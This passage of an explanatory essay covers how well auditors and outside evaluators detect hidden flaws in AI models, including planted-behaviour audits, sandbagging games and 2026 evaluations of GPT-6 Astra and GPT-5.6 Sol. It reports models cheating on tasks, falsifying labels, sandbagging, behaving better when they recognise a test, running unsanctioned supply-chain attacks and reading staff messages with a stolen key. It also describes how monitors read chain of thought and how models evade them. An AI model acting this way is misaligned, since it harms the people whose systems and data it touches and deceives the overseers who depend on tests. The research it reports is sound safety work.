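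Researchers who plant flaws in an AI system know how many there are, so they can count how many the testers find. Fraud researchers had to infer from the collapse of one audit firm how likely fraud was to be detected.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. One behaviour was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was inventing sources when users asked about AI safety. The researchers combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. Their auditor was an AI agent running on one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it questioned one model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination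 of model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
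| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The auditor often failed to use its tools and evidence. Without the helper, it never tried the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Extra evidence could also mislead it. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those. In one case a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input formats of programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was faking its solutions to coding problems. Like Calder's billing clerk, the auditor didn't see what the evidence meant, and it went on asking general questions about puzzles.

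Success depended just as much on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent.

Later experiments found similar variation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an auditing agent to look for planted biases in models that answered medical questions. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could only question the models, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often they mentioned the bias in their chain of thought. This kind of agent is therefore best at finding flaws that the model writes about. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the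 behaviour an auditing program brings out can depend on the background information it receives, so two auditors using the same program might report different results for the same model.

### Whether the success rate carries over

None of these percentages tell us how likely an auditor is to detect flaws that arise by accident, and it is hard to say even whether they are too high or too low. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small part of a model and leaves traces that tools can detect. A flaw that emerges gradually over months of training may be more spread out and harder to find. The auditor also knew that each model had something to find, and it was not penalized for wrong guesses.

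An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives a reason to expect the opposite. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team built the models and tried to fool the other. It trained the sandbagging directly into the weights, so the models didn't need to reason about it in their chain of thought, where a tester might have read it. A real model that worked out its own reasons for sandbagging might be easier to catch, though Taylor and colleagues add that it might also adapt to the testers' methods.

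This experiment also included honest models to measure false alarms. The testers misjudged most of the models. They accused honest ones because the other team had given those models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The testers did somewhat better when they were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer reliably brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

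An outside tester with only an interface, like someone who applies an accounting score, works from what the company lets the public see. Both will raise mostly false alarms if the flaw they are looking for is rare. Both also miss a lot. The F-score's stricter cut-off caught about one misstatement in five, and Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor, using conversation alone, found about one planted flaw in three. But the tester can follow up a suspicion immediately with a hundred more questions, while the person with the accounting score has to wait for the next annual report.

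### What outside testers found in 2026

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. Three of them reported on OpenAI's leading models in 2026, with different access and different reasons for caution. The results for Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model.

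| Tester and model | Access | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Before release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off | Completed attacks on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of simulated runs | The model's reasoning often considered that the setting might be simulated |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with the chain of thought | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | The model's reasoning often mentioned being tested |
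| METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | Interface to the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Could complete software tasks of anywhere from 11 to more than 270 hours | The model cheated on many tasks |

AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet. Astra often attacked unrelated open-source software and invented identities to persuade its developers to accept malicious code. Older models did this less often, in 6.3 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's report gives an earlier count of 60 runs in 499 when the instructions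 didn't mention the internet and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI had tested for a similar fault and got the opposite ranking. It placed an extra, forbidden target beside very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether a model would attack it to get the answer. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The results may both be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A tester who had run only one test would have misjudged which model to trust in the other situation.

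AISI designed its test after models had attacked real open-source projects, so it already knew what to look for. In October, according to its list of posts, AISI also published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned attack of this kind during AISI's testing. How to spot failures that no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question", according to the institute. Nobody knows how many accidental flaws Astra has, so the share that AISI found is unknown.

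METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability.

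METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. The post appeared on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to recognise as its own agents' work.

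A test of ability is easier to interpret when the model succeeds, because a failure can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network, but both Astra models did break in.

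### Models that recognise a test

The main threat to this testing is that a model may behave well because something in the conversation marks it as a test. Volkswagen's cars similarly lowered their emissions when they were being tested, but engineers wrote the software that did this. A model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which was which. They scored the answers by AUC, the measure Bao and colleagues used for fraud models, on which guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

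This measures whether a model can make the distinction when asked. Testers usually read its chain of thought to judge whether it does so unprompted. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested had risen from 20 to 80 percent during training. Apollo found a rate of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and 50.6 percent at Astra's highest setting. It therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model either way. Another outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model for the same reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

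A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them and not mentioned it.

Suppose a model leaks private data in a share *m* of the conversations it treats as real, and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the tester will see

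measured rate = *m* × (1 − *r*)

If *m* is 2 percent and the model recognises half the tests, she sees leaks in 1 percent of them, so she underestimates the problem but still finds it. If the model recognises 99 percent of the tests, she will see one leak in 5,000 tests and may well miss it. She could correct for this if she knew *r*, but counting how often the chain of thought mentions being tested probably gives too low a figure, and asking the model outright may give too high a one.

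Believing that its surroundings are simulated can also make a model behave worse. According to OpenAI's report, models from other developers had wrongly concluded in earlier incidents that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then acted outside their limits on real systems. A model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

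### Realistic tests, internal readings and monitoring

Testers can respond by making tests harder to recognise, but this is difficult. When AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was, the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

OpenAI tested its models on 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo that turn, with another model simulating the results of their actions. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of these replays, far below the rates in Apollo's invented scenarios but well above the 0.76 percent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI's monitoring model flagged seriously unwanted behaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's.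 In one replay, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read staff messages. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, which is some evidence that Astra didn't behave better only when it recognised a test.

Neither model received the highest-level flag, which is for behaviour that is part of a wider harmful plan. By the 3/*n* rule, such behaviour could still occur as often as once in about 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor missed nothing.

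A tester with the weights can examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models could tell test prompts from real ones in all six. Other researchers altered the activations linked to recognising a test and found that the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. A tester could therefore try to make a model treat a test as real and see whether it misbehaves more. But Li and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights. Taylor and colleagues' testers did better with internal readings than with questions, but the odd habits that the other team had planted caused false alarms with both methods.

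Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of realism because the conversations are real. OpenAI now runs a monitor on all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. The monitor can catch a failure only as it happens or afterwards, and it also has the base-rate problem. OpenAI says that every flag at the highest level so far has been a false alarm, excluding flags from tests of the monitor.

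The monitor also relies partly on the chain of thought, which has become less informative. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and omits more of the incriminating material. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI says the results show the need for auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought. Inspecting a model's weights is one such method, but only OpenAI can decide who inspects Astra's.
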